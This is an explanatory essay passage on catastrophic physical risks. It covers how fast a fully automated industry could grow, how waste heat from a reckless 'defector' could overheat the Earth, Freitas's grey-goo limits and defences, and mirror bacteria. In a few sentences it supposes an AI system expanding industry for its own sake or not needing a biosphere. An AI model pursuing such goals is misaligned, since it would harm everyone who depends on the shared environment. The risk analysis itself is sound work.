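These rates apply only after an economy has shifted towards heavy industry. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from today's American economy and finds that energy output takes about four years to double the first time and about half as long the second. A simpler calculation there is more relevant to a defector, because it shows that a small start delays exponential growth surprisingly little. If investors put just 0.1% of national output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, total output still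 doubles in about twelve years.

In the third part of the series, factories can choose methods that suit cheap machine labour. They drop offices and drivers' cabs, build equipment that wears out sooner, and sometimes return to the labour-intensive methods of 1947. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months, although Binder calls this part a grab bag of effects, each with its own uncertainties.

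### From years to weeks

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates a similar starting speed with cruder methods. American manufacturers each year add value equal to about half that of their plant and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or less with tireless machines and better management. A humanoid robot could earn back its price in about five months, but the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimated doubling time to a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar settle on about a year, though they also write "a few years" in their appendix.

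Unlike Binder, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up. Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them, and if robots become twice as easy to build, the robot population grows twice as fast. Based on the record of other industries, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the population, the first three last a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Seventeen doublings would then take about six years instead of seventeen, and the last would take eleven days.

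For the final speed they look to biology. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest doubling time that machines might reach, perhaps by becoming very small. (Microscopic replicators raise problems of their own, because they could feed on living things.)

The starting speed seems much better supported than the acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and they extrapolate learning curves from ordinary industries across a billionfold increase in the number of robots. They concede that the factories and infrastructure robots need may not get cheaper as quickly as the robots. Fruit flies have brains and can reproduce in days, but a self-replicating industry would also have to build infrastructure such as steelworks.

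### Chips, customers and likelihood

Some of Binder's readers suspect that advanced computer chips would limit growth, since chipmakers depend on a very complex supply chain with long lead times. Binder's figures give some reason to doubt this. Data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the round-the-clock doubling time from 0.9 years to 1.5. But a shortage of even a cheap part can stop a production line, and Binder has conceded that one of the larger sectors could contain a hidden chip bottleneck. The problem would be worse for a lone defector. Binder's economy is closed and contains every industry it needs, whereas an actor with 1% of the world's industry may own no advanced chip factory and would then have to buy chips from the people it was endangering.

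A defector in an arms race, or an AI system that wants more machines for their own sake, does not need customers. Other readers ask who would buy the output, because people do not want a new car every other day. That would matter in an economy that served consumers.

A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, raised a more general objection. The reader thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That is fair, though Binder's method finds the fastest growth that the equipment allows, so it could hardly show how likely that growth is. The possibility alone is worrying here, because only one actor has to pursue it.

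### How much heat can the Earth shed?

Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface emits σ*T*⁴ watts, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A planet that receives more energy than it emits warms until the two are equal again.

The Sun sends about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it directly. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that faces the Sun, so the average is 340, and the planet reflects about 30% of that. It absorbs the remaining 238. The average surface temperature is 288 K, or 15°C, at which the ground emits 390 watts per square metre, but the atmosphere sends so much of this back that only about 61% escapes. If industry adds *Q* watts per square metre, the balance is

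238 + *Q* = 0.61 σ*T*⁴

and dividing this by the same equation without *Q* gives

*T* = 288 × (1 + *Q*/238)^¼

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). That is 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres of surface, enough to warm it by about a hundredth of a degree. A thousandfold increase, to 20,000 TW, would add about 40 watts per square metre and warm the surface by roughly 10 or 11 degrees.

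Feedbacks would probably make this worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the equation leaves that out. It also treats the planet as a single point, although heat would build up most where the machines were.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use the same balance to ask how long a growing technological civilisation can keep its planet habitable. They quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human activity would become comparable to heat from sunlight in less than two hundred years. For now, the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times the heat people release directly.

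Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. One is a rapid warming of 6 degrees, which some ecological models suggest could be enough to make global biodiversity collapse. The other is a warming of 42 degrees, to about 330 K, at which a planet may begin to lose its water to space. They also mention a study suggesting that 12 degrees would make large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets a much laxer "Kelvin Limit" at the boiling point of water. The power needed for each follows from the equation above, if all of it comes from sources that add heat:

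| Warming | Added heat (W per square metre) | Total power (TW) | Doublings from today | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 20 | 10,000 | 9 | 630 |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 22,000 | 10 | 700 |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 88,000 | 12 | 840 |
| 85 degrees (boiling) | 432 | 220,000 | 13.4 | 940 |

Balbi and Lingam likewise find that a planet loses its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years if energy use grows by 1% a year. Growth of 2% a year, the average since the Industrial Revolution, would roughly halve that time. The choice of threshold makes little difference, because fewer than five doublings of energy use separate ecological collapse from boiling seas. If energy use doubled every year, it would pass every threshold in the table in less than fourteen years.

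The 1,000-year figure is not a forecast. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that the historical record statistically rules out steady growth of 1% a year, and cites a study of ten possible futures over the next thousand years, only four of which keep growing. This is a good objection to extending today's trend for centuries, but it applies less to a defector whose industry needs to grow for only a decade or two, by a process that has never existed before.

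The table also shows that added heat equal to less than a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would cause 6 degrees of warming. Trouble would therefore start at a much lower level of energy production than Davidson and Hadshar suggest when they say that the Earth would become uninhabitable if industry produced significantly more energy than the planet gets from the Sun.

### The 6.5-year countdown

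Zhu and Zhu (2026) give a far shorter time in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They start from the Earth's energy imbalance, the amount by which the energy it absorbs exceeds the energy it emits. The imbalance is now 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. They estimate that warming the planet by one degree, which mostly means warming the upper ocean, takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules. The 0.3 degrees of warming left before 1.5°C would therefore take about 1.42 × 10²³ joules, which the current imbalance would supply in 6.5 years.

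The division is correct, but very little of the heat it counts comes from machines. In *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) put direct waste heat at 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, a thirty-sixth of the imbalance, and accept that ending it would barely change the date. Greenhouse gases cause nearly all the rest. At today's rate, waste heat alone would take about 240 years to supply the same 1.42 × 10²³ joules, even if none of it escaped to space.

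Zhu and Zhu also say that unchecked growth in AI computing could shorten the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five, computers would have to add an average of about 200 TW over the whole period, ten times the world's total energy use today. Binder's fully automated economy takes about four years to double its energy output, so it can't add that much in anything close to five years. And 1.5°C of warming, though harmful, is far from making the planet unlivable. The countdown is about climate change, and is no reason to expect machines to overheat the Earth this decade.

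### One defector among growing economies

Suppose a defector starts with 1% of the world's industry and uses 0.2 TW, about as much as the United Kingdom. It burns the cheapest fuel, reinvests everything and doubles its energy use every year. The other 99% use cleaner energy, let people consume, and double their energy use every two years. After *t* years the defector uses 0.2 × 2ᵗ TW and the others use 19.8 × 2^(*t*/2) TW. These are equal when 2^(*t*/2) = 99, after about 13 years.

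For simplicity, we assume that both sides use energy sources that add heat. The last column shows how much the planet would eventually warm if power use stayed level from then on.

| Year | Defector (TW) | Everyone else (TW) | Eventual warming (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 19.8 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 112 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 205 | 634 | 0.5 |
| 13.3 | 1,960 | 1,960 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 6,600 | 3,600 | 5.8 |
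| 16 | 13,100 | 5,100 | 10 |

When the defector catches up, each side uses nearly 2,000 TW, so the restrained majority is producing half the heat. Without the defector, the majority's growth would take the world to 20,000 TW after about 20 years. The defector brings that date forward by less than four years. Growing more slowly than the most reckless actor is therefore not enough to protect the planet. If everyone expands like this, the world needs a limit on total heat, whoever produces it.

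A defector matters most if the others accept a limit. Suppose they hold their energy use at today's level while the defector keeps growing. The defector needs about 17 doublings to get from 0.2 TW to 20,000 TW, which takes 17 years at one doubling a year, so the others' restraint delays the result by only a few months compared with the race in the table. The defector would need about 37 years at a doubling time of 2.2 years, 6 to 11 years with the faster methods in Binder's third part, and about 6 years if growth accelerated as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

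The rest of the world isn't much safer if the defector starts smaller. A defector that starts with one gigawatt, the output of a single large power station and 0.005% of the world total, needs 24 doublings instead of 17.

Overheating the planet would be harder than the arithmetic implies, because the defector would have limited territory in which to release heat. If that territory covered 1% of the world's land, an industry of 20,000 TW would release more than 13,000 watts per square metre, day and night, which is over ten times the strength of full sunlight at noon. The machines would overheat unless the defector could release the heat into the sea or spread across other people's land. Even at 2,000 TW, the industry would release 1,300 watts per square metre. It would therefore have to cross borders or occupy the oceans well before it could overheat the planet. Until year 13, the others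 would have more industrial capacity than the defector and could use it to resist, though they might not act in time.

The oceans would delay the warming, so anyone relying on temperature readings would notice the danger too late. On Zhu and Zhu's estimate of the heat needed to warm the planet by one degree, 20,000 TW would warm it by about 1.3 degrees a year at first. An industry that had doubled every year until it reached that output would have caused less than 2 degrees of warming by then, and most of the rest would arrive over the next decade or two. Land would warm sooner than the sea.

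By the same calculation, the planet would cool over a similar period once the machines stopped and no longer produced waste heat. The overheating would be irreversible only if nobody could switch the industry off, or if people and species died before anyone did.

### Sunlight and land

Coal could not power an industry of 20,000 TW, which would need about 25 trillion tonnes a year, some 3,000 times what the world burns now. (Long before then, the carbon dioxide would do more damage than the heat.) Today's nuclear reactors would need over a billion tonnes of uranium a year, because they release less than 1% of the energy in mined uranium. A defector would therefore need breeder reactors, which use nearly all of the uranium, or working fusion power. Both are physically possible, but the calculation of 17 doublings assumes that the defector has one of them.

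The obvious alternative is sunlight, which warms the Earth whether or not a machine uses it first. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. But Balbi and Lingam note that solar panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that would have gone back into space. If the surroundings reflect 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect none, the extra heat is 30% of the power the panels collect.

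That figure assumes perfect panels, which turn all the light they absorb into useful power. A more realistic panel in a sunny place, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, might turn 20% of the light into 40 watts of electricity. If the panel reflects 10% of the light and the sand beneath it would have reflected 30%, it absorbs an extra 40 watts, as much as the electricity it delivers. On ground as dark as the panel, it adds no heat. Even on sand, it adds less heat than a nuclear plant, which releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Supplying 2,000 TW of electricity from reactors would warm the planet by about 3.5 degrees, compared with at most about 1.2 degrees from panels of this kind.

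At 40 watts per square metre, producing 2,000 TW of solar power would take 50 million square kilometres, a third of Earth's land and roughly as much as people now use for crops and pasture combined. Panels on all dry land, including Antarctica, would produce at most about 6,000 TW. To reach 20,000 TW, they would have to cover nearly the whole globe, oceans included.

An industry that ran on ordinary sunlight would thus run out of room before it overheated the planet. It could still make the planet unlivable for most people by taking the fields that feed them and the forests and grasslands that other species need. But it is unlikely to do so through carelessness alone, because somebody already owns or farms most of the useful land, and the defector would have to buy them out or drive them off. Waste heat from reactors crosses borders by itself, so it better fits the scenario of one actor ruining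 a shared environment.

Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming the power down would avoid the shortage of land but would still heat the planet. Balbi and Lingam point out that this brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth, so it warms the surface as a reactor does.

### Moving the industry into space

If the machines that use the power are in space as well, their heat never reaches the ground. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving energy-intensive operations such as AI data centres off the planet, where radiators would send the heat into space.

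Cooling is difficult in space because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. In the first part of *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu still recommend orbital data centres as a way to keep waste heat away from Earth, but warn that the radiators would span several square kilometres and that the rocket launches would heat the Earth. In the second part, a month later, they say that weak cooling and the cost of launches rule the idea out on any useful scale.

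Neither radiating the heat nor launching the equipment looks like a decisive obstacle to moving industry into space. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a flat radiator at 27°C emits about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so radiating a gigawatt takes a little over one square kilometre. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of equipment, and that equipment weighs 10 kilograms for each kilowatt it uses, then after about two months the equipment will have kept more heat off the Earth than its launch produced. The weight is a guess, but equipment ten times as heavy would still take less than two years to do so. Factories that mined the Moon or asteroids for their materials would need few launches.

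Careful economies could therefore keep growing for a long time without overheating the Earth if they did most of their growing in space. A defector that doesn't mind damaging the planet has less reason to do this, because rivers and seas make it easy to cool machines on Earth. It will leave only when growth in space becomes faster or safer from interference.

Space industry could also threaten the Earth by cooling it. A swarm of solar collectors that blocked 8% of the planet's sunlight would cool the surface by about 6 degrees, according to the same equation used to calculate the warming. Like a reactor's owner, the swarm's owner could be far from the harm.

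## Could self-replicating machines consume the living world?

A self-replicating machine the size of a bacterium could drift across every border. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of this in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. He imagined inedible artificial plants that crowd out real ones, and tough artificial bacteria that eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Other nanotechnologists came to call the danger "grey goo".

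Nobody has built a self-replicating machine that could consume the living world, or the general-purpose molecular assembler that would have to come first. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first systematic study of what physics would allow. Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how fast such machines could consume the living world, a process he called "ecophagy", and what would slow them down. He concluded that every case he examined seemed to allow early detection and an effective defence, but one of those cases makes his conclusion hard to accept.

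### Growth, wind and scarce elements

Self-replicating machines built from carbon would consume living things because rock contains very little carbon or usable energy. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Freitas estimates the world's living matter at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, which contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines.

How fast they could multiply depends on *τ*, the time a machine takes to make its own mass. Freitas estimates that the simplest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms, weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and need at least 100 seconds to make a copy. (The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes, and can digest only certain foods.) If every new part goes to work as soon as it is finished, a starting mass *M*₀ grows in time *t* to

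*M* = *M*₀ e^(*t*/*τ*)

so it multiplies by about 2.7 in each period *τ*. Going from one machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg takes about 76 periods, which at 100 seconds each is a little over two hours.

Machines from a single release could not spread that fast. They would drift no faster than the wind, at about 10 metres a second, and would take roughly a month to reach the far side of the planet. Releasing them from more sites divides that time by the square root of the number of sites, so a hundred sites would cut it to about three days. Freitas therefore does not rely on dispersal to rule out rapid destruction.

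Scarce elements could also slow replication. The designs Freitas examines contain 4 to 8% sulphur, whereas living matter contains only 0.2%. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, so that converting everything would take about three and a half days instead of two hours. Plankton in the open ocean face a similar shortage of iron. Engineers might be able to relax this limit with a design that needs different elements.

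Machines that consumed all living matter would not run out of oxygen. Burning an equal mass of sugar would use only 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so people could still breathe, though they would have nothing to eat.

### Why heat is the tightest limit

Waste heat limits the machines far more, just as it limits a growing industry. Taking biological molecules apart and rebuilding them as a diamond-like material gives off heat, which Drexler estimated at about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. Machines with a total mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg that copied themselves every 100 seconds would give off more than 10²¹ watts, nearly seven thousand times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That heat would boil or burn the remaining biomass long before the machines could consume it all.

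To avoid this, the machines would have to slow down. Converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kg of biomass at 100 MJ per kilogram releases 5 × 10²³ joules. Freitas uses the Stefan-Boltzmann law to calculate that a planet 4 degrees warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, which would remove that heat in about 20 months. He chose 4 degrees because it is roughly the warming that climate scientists would detect immediately. Machines that worked faster would warm the planet more, and people would notice them sooner.

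The table gives Freitas's times for three levels of waste heat. His simple model leaves out greenhouse gases, so it starts from an average temperature of 8°C, which means the first row represents 4 degrees of warming.

| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 6 to 7 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
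| 100°C | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

Strictly, these times are for the last doubling, to which Freitas assigns all the heat. At 27°C and 100 MJ per kilogram, heat starts to limit growth when the machines weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. They could in principle reach that mass in under two hours, but each doubling after that would take about twice as long as the one before. Freitas allows seven months for the remaining 17 doublings. Nearly all the destruction would therefore happen while the planet was visibly heating up.

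The 20-month estimate may be too long. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished product, and living things contain enough carbon to make only 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. Counting only the product reduces the heat to 1.2 × 10²³ joules, close to what the whole biosphere would release if it burned. That shortens the time to between four and five months. But Freitas's model planet sheds heat more easily than the real one, and he notes that a realistic value would add about 40% to the time. With both corrections, the estimate is six or seven months.

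The oceans would make this heat harder to detect, as they would with heat from industry. On Zhu and Zhu's figures, even 5 × 10²³ joules would warm the planet by only about a degree once the sea had absorbed them. However, Freitas places 99.98% of living matter on land, and 10¹⁶ watts spread over all the world's land is more than 65 watts per square metre. Infrared satellites should detect that well before the planet's average temperature had risen by 4 degrees.

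Machines could keep cool by consuming living matter very slowly, but then it might regrow faster than they consume it. Freitas estimates that natural regrowth could replace between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year.

### Machines that feed on rock, sea or air

Heat protects living things less if the machines consume something else first. In one of three such cases that Freitas considers, "grey lichen" would grow on bare rock using sunlight. It would take at least 2.6 years to match the mass of life on land, which leaves plenty of time to find it.

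"Grey plankton" are hypothetical machines that would feed on methane stored in the sea floor. Freitas calculates that they would noticeably warm the bottom water once they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total, when they had used less than a billionth of the available carbon. This seems optimistic, because the heat they would release (0.005 watts per square metre of seabed) is only a tenth of his own figure for the heat that flows naturally out of the Earth. Detecting them this early also would not guarantee much time to respond. With the 1,000-second replication time he assumes here and no heat limit, they could multiply a thousandfold in less than two hours.

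The most troubling case is "grey dust", which would build itself from gases in the air, run on sunlight, and multiply until it blocked out the sky. Freitas thinks such machines would be very difficult to make but finds no physical law against them. He is optimistic about land-based machines because the heat they would add limits them, but that limit hardly applies to the dust, since most of the sunlight it absorbed would have warmed the Earth anyway.

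He gives the dust a replication time of 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and assumes that existing instruments would detect it at 1% of full darkening. Starting from one machine, the population reaches 1% after about 1.85 days and 100% after 2.0 days. The hundredfold increase from detection to full darkening takes 2,750 × ln 100 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

Freitas claims that every scenario permits early detection, and that detection would allow defenders to deploy quickly and effectively. In this case, someone would see the dust before the sky went dark, but three and a half hours would be enough for an effective deployment only if the defence were already built, in position and authorised to act.

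Defenders could have more time for several reasons. The two-day figure assumes that wind does not hold the dust back, although Freitas estimates that spreading from a single site would take a month. The replication time assumes bright sun. His energy calculation gives replication times of about 3,000 to 14,600 seconds for machines of this size, and the slowest would give defenders nearly 19 hours of warning. The machines would also stop growing at night.

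Darkening the sky would not immediately cause irreversible damage either. Freitas's "complete" darkening means the machines' combined shadows equal the area of the Earth. Many shadows would overlap, so more than a third of the direct light could still get through. A similar amount of new dust would then arrive every 46 minutes, so real darkness would follow within hours. But growth would no longer be exponential, and the dust would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Most plants can probably survive some days without light, so defenders could have days or weeks to respond if they were able to clear the sky.

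Making the monitors a million times more sensitive would add only ten and a half hours of warning, because the dust multiplies so quickly. Dust counters in the clean rooms of chip factories can register about ten particles in a cubic metre of air. Freitas suggests that more discriminating versions might detect the dust when each cubic metre held about five machines, at less than a hundred-millionth of full darkening. That would give roughly 14 hours' warning.

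The monitors would also have to pick out those five machines from about 20 million natural particles, Freitas's figure for quiet country air. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015), a paper on how astronomers could recognise a planet that its inhabitants had ruined, predicts that grey goo would leave a great deal of dust with a single grain size. Natural dust comes in many sizes, so monitors on Earth could look for uniform grains as a possible clue.

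### Freitas's case for defence

Freitas argues that defenders with comparable technology would have three advantages over replicators that are still multiplying. First, they can prepare by building defensive machines and placing them around the world. Second, they are more efficient, because the attackers must copy themselves and survive at the same time, while the defenders only have to fight. Third, wrecking a complicated machine takes less energy and material than building one. He thinks only preparation remains fully effective once the replicators stop multiplying and concentrate on destruction.

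He also works out how large a defence must be. Suppose a defensive machine takes a time *t*_d to find and disable a replicator, and the replicator takes *τ* to copy itself. Defenders with total mass *M*_d can stop a replicator population of mass *M*_r from growing if

*M*_d ≥ (*t*_d / *τ*) *M*_r

If a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable a replicator, and a replicator takes 100 seconds to copy itself, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. If finding and disabling one takes 1,000 seconds, they need ten times the attackers' mass. Freitas expects this to take much less time than copying in most cases. That is plausible where replicators are crowded together, but early in an outbreak they would be rare, and a defender might search for a long time before finding one.

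To remove grey dust, he proposes using machines that cannot copy themselves, each carrying a piece of very fine net. If defenders launched 88 kg of them from each of a million sites, about one per town, the nets would cover the Earth and filter out the dust as they sank through the air. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes and take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once.

The first sweep would take seven times as long as the three and a half hours of warning, so the sky would go dark before it ended. Freitas accepts that one sweep might not be enough. If one dust machine in a million survived, the survivors could restore the population in under 11 hours, before a second sweep was half finished. He mentions a faster arrangement that would filter all the air in about 15 minutes, but it would need 10,000 times as much mesh, about 44 million tonnes.

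Freitas's policy proposals include continuous infrared surveillance of the whole Earth by satellite, to find unexplained hot spots, and a long research programme on defences. He also wants an immediate international moratorium on "autonomous foraging replicators" made from nonbiological hardware, though simulations could continue. Infrared surveillance is suited to finding machines that eat forests, but it would do little to reveal solar-powered dust. Defenders would need the direct air sampling that Freitas also recommends to detect the dust.

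### Finney's objections and Bradbury's reply

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) welcomed the numbers but did not find them reassuring. He thought the 20-month scenario was absurd because the machines would need that long only to avoid being noticed, and people would notice the loss of a city well before the planet warmed by 4 degrees.

He also thought that 100 MJ per kilogram was too wasteful. By Freitas's own figures, plants use only 38 MJ to fix a kilogram of carbon. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven-month scenario would take about three weeks, and Finney feared that at Drexler's theoretical best of 0.1 MJ it would take minutes. According to the table, it would take minutes only if the machines let the planet reach boiling point, but even at 27°C the last doubling would take just three hours.

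Finney also complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy. To guard the whole biosphere, Freitas imagines 10²¹ tiny monitors that enter every plant, animal and fungal cell about once a year and spend 100 seconds checking it. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts. Finney considered this among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable. He thought it unfair to match it against replicators less efficient than a green plant, because crude replicators could destroy the world many times over before anyone had built such a system.

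Robert Bradbury replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He had commented on earlier versions of the paper, so he was not a neutral judge, but he agreed that people would probably notice sooner and said that the paper was meant to set limits. He argued that chemical processes that waste little heat must run slowly, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than living cells, which have had billions of years to improve.

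Bradbury also denied that the replicators and the defence were mismatched. Defence would start with simple monitoring of heat and gases using existing instruments, and would grow more sophisticated as the replicators did. He thought it mattered little whether people had seven months or 20, because they could deploy prepared defences in days or weeks, and 20 months would not save them if they had not taken the threat seriously.

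The trade-off between speed and efficiency is a good answer to the most alarming of Finney's numbers, although it rests partly on nobody having found a design yet that is both fast and efficient. The claim about deployment is weaker, because a response that takes weeks could come too late for Finney's three-week scenario. Neither post discusses the grey-dust case, in which a response that takes days would come after the darkening.

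For a lone defector, the crucial assumption is that the attacker and the defenders have similar technology. Careful actors who run most of the world's laboratories and AI systems should be able to match or surpass the defector's technology, but they would have to pay for defences while the threat was still hypothetical. Bradbury conceded that an unprepared world might be overwhelmed.

### Would a global shield be safe?

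The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) had already objected to Drexler's proposed shield of defensive nanomachines, which would act as a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the living things it was meant to protect. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous research instead.

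In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) report that Joy later called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous" that he couldn't imagine anyone trying to deploy it. They reply that a ban on all research would fail and would mainly hold back responsible groups, leaving the world defenceless when somebody else built the weapon. They prefer to ban the most dangerous systems and regulate safer ones more lightly. They note that by 2003 Joy himself wanted to give "the good guys a head start".

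This is a reason to develop defences, but it doesn't show that a shield would be safe. Freitas prefers defenders that cannot copy themselves, which helps because a faulty one could not multiply. But 10²¹ machines with access to every cell could do enormous harm without multiplying if a design flaw or a hostile operator turned them against their hosts. Bradbury's ideas for defence include stockpiled radiation weapons, and he compared the collateral damage to the harm our immune systems do to us.

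Whoever controlled a permanent shield would therefore become another actor able to ruin the shared environment. The atmospheric nets are less worrying in this respect because defenders could keep them in storage until an alarm, but someone would then have to decide within hours to release them.

### Accidents and malice

Drexler warned in 1986 that the disaster could begin with a simple laboratory accident. By 2004 he no longer thought so. That year he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. According to Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, the paper's message is that systems which do not replicate themselves make molecular manufacturing simpler and more efficient. A desktop factory could hold its tiny fabricators in place and supply them with power and prepared materials. The fabricators would be unable to move about, live off natural resources or mutate.

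That is a strong answer to the fear of accidents. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of abilities that a wild replicator would have to combine in one tiny device. It must move, protect itself from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry its own blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever it finds, and build copies. A factory's fabricators can only build, and they stop working when someone unplugs them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024) also considers the chance of designing a grey-goo machine by accident to be vanishingly small.

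If engineers ever needed replicators, they could make them safer still. Freitas and Merkle helped draft voluntary guidelines, published by the Foresight Institute, under which artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in nature. One suggested safeguard is to make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist outside the factory.

None of this would stop somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe, because they would not care that free-roaming replicators are an inefficient way to make things. Freitas and Merkle concede that people can still build a machine that is unnecessary. Their possible culprits include blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists, like those who release computer viruses. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, also considers abuse a greater danger than accident.

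Phoenix and Drexler call for a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They also argue that building one would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to, because other weapons would be easier to make and more useful. The point about motive is probably right for governments, which want weapons they can aim. It applies less to an omnicidal operator or an AI system that does not need a biosphere. The main protection against those actors is the difficulty of the engineering, which capable AI would reduce. *A Comprehensive Analysis* proposes that manufacturing systems check each design and block any replicators, which would work as long as nobody could remove the check.

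The engineering has turned out to be harder than some people expected. In 2000 Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but more than twenty-six years later nobody has built one. Physicists can position single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope. At one atom per second, assembling the 70 million in Freitas's simplest replicator would take more than two years, and the replicator would still have to survive and feed itself outdoors. AI might shorten this work considerably, but nobody knows by how much. For now, the only things that can move, protect themselves, carry their own blueprints, digest what they find and build copies of themselves are living organisms, and biologists already know how to alter those.

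## Could one released organism do irreversible damage to ecosystems?

Organisms introduced in small numbers have already spread across continents. Chestnut blight, an Asian fungus first noticed in New York in 1904, killed about four billion American chestnut trees over roughly fifty years. People introduced it by accident and have never managed to eradicate it. But the fungus attacks only a few kinds of tree, and the forests survived. An organism that threatened people everywhere would have to harm far more species and escape whatever normally limits microbes.

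Many biologists fear that mirror bacteria could do irreversible damage to ecosystems. These are hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, and nobody has made one. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis had earlier proposed, in their book *Regenesis*, that mirror life would be self-contained and would not affect other living things. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

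In 2024, 38 scientists, including George Church, argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*) that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They write that most of them at first doubted the danger, and that some had hoped to create the bacteria themselves. If an earlier project had succeeded before this warning, a well-meaning laboratory with a public grant might have created the danger.

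### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other and, like left and right hands, cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call these molecules chiral, or handed. All known life builds DNA and RNA with right-handed sugars and makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. Proteins that cut, copy or recognise other molecules usually work on only one form. Some small molecules, such as carbon dioxide, are identical to their mirror images, so they are compatible with either ordinary or mirror-image life.

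A mirror bacterium would have the mirror image of every chiral molecule in a natural bacterium. Its parts would fit one another, so on its own it should work as well as its natural counterpart. It would differ only in how it interacts with other living things. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

### Why natural defences might fail

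An animal's immune system first recognises characteristic molecules on a microbe, nearly all of which are handed. Immune cells then swallow the microbe, cut its proteins into fragments and display these to other cells, which help organise antibody production. Adamala and colleagues think mirror bacteria would disrupt each of these steps, and that plants and insects would have similar trouble fighting them.

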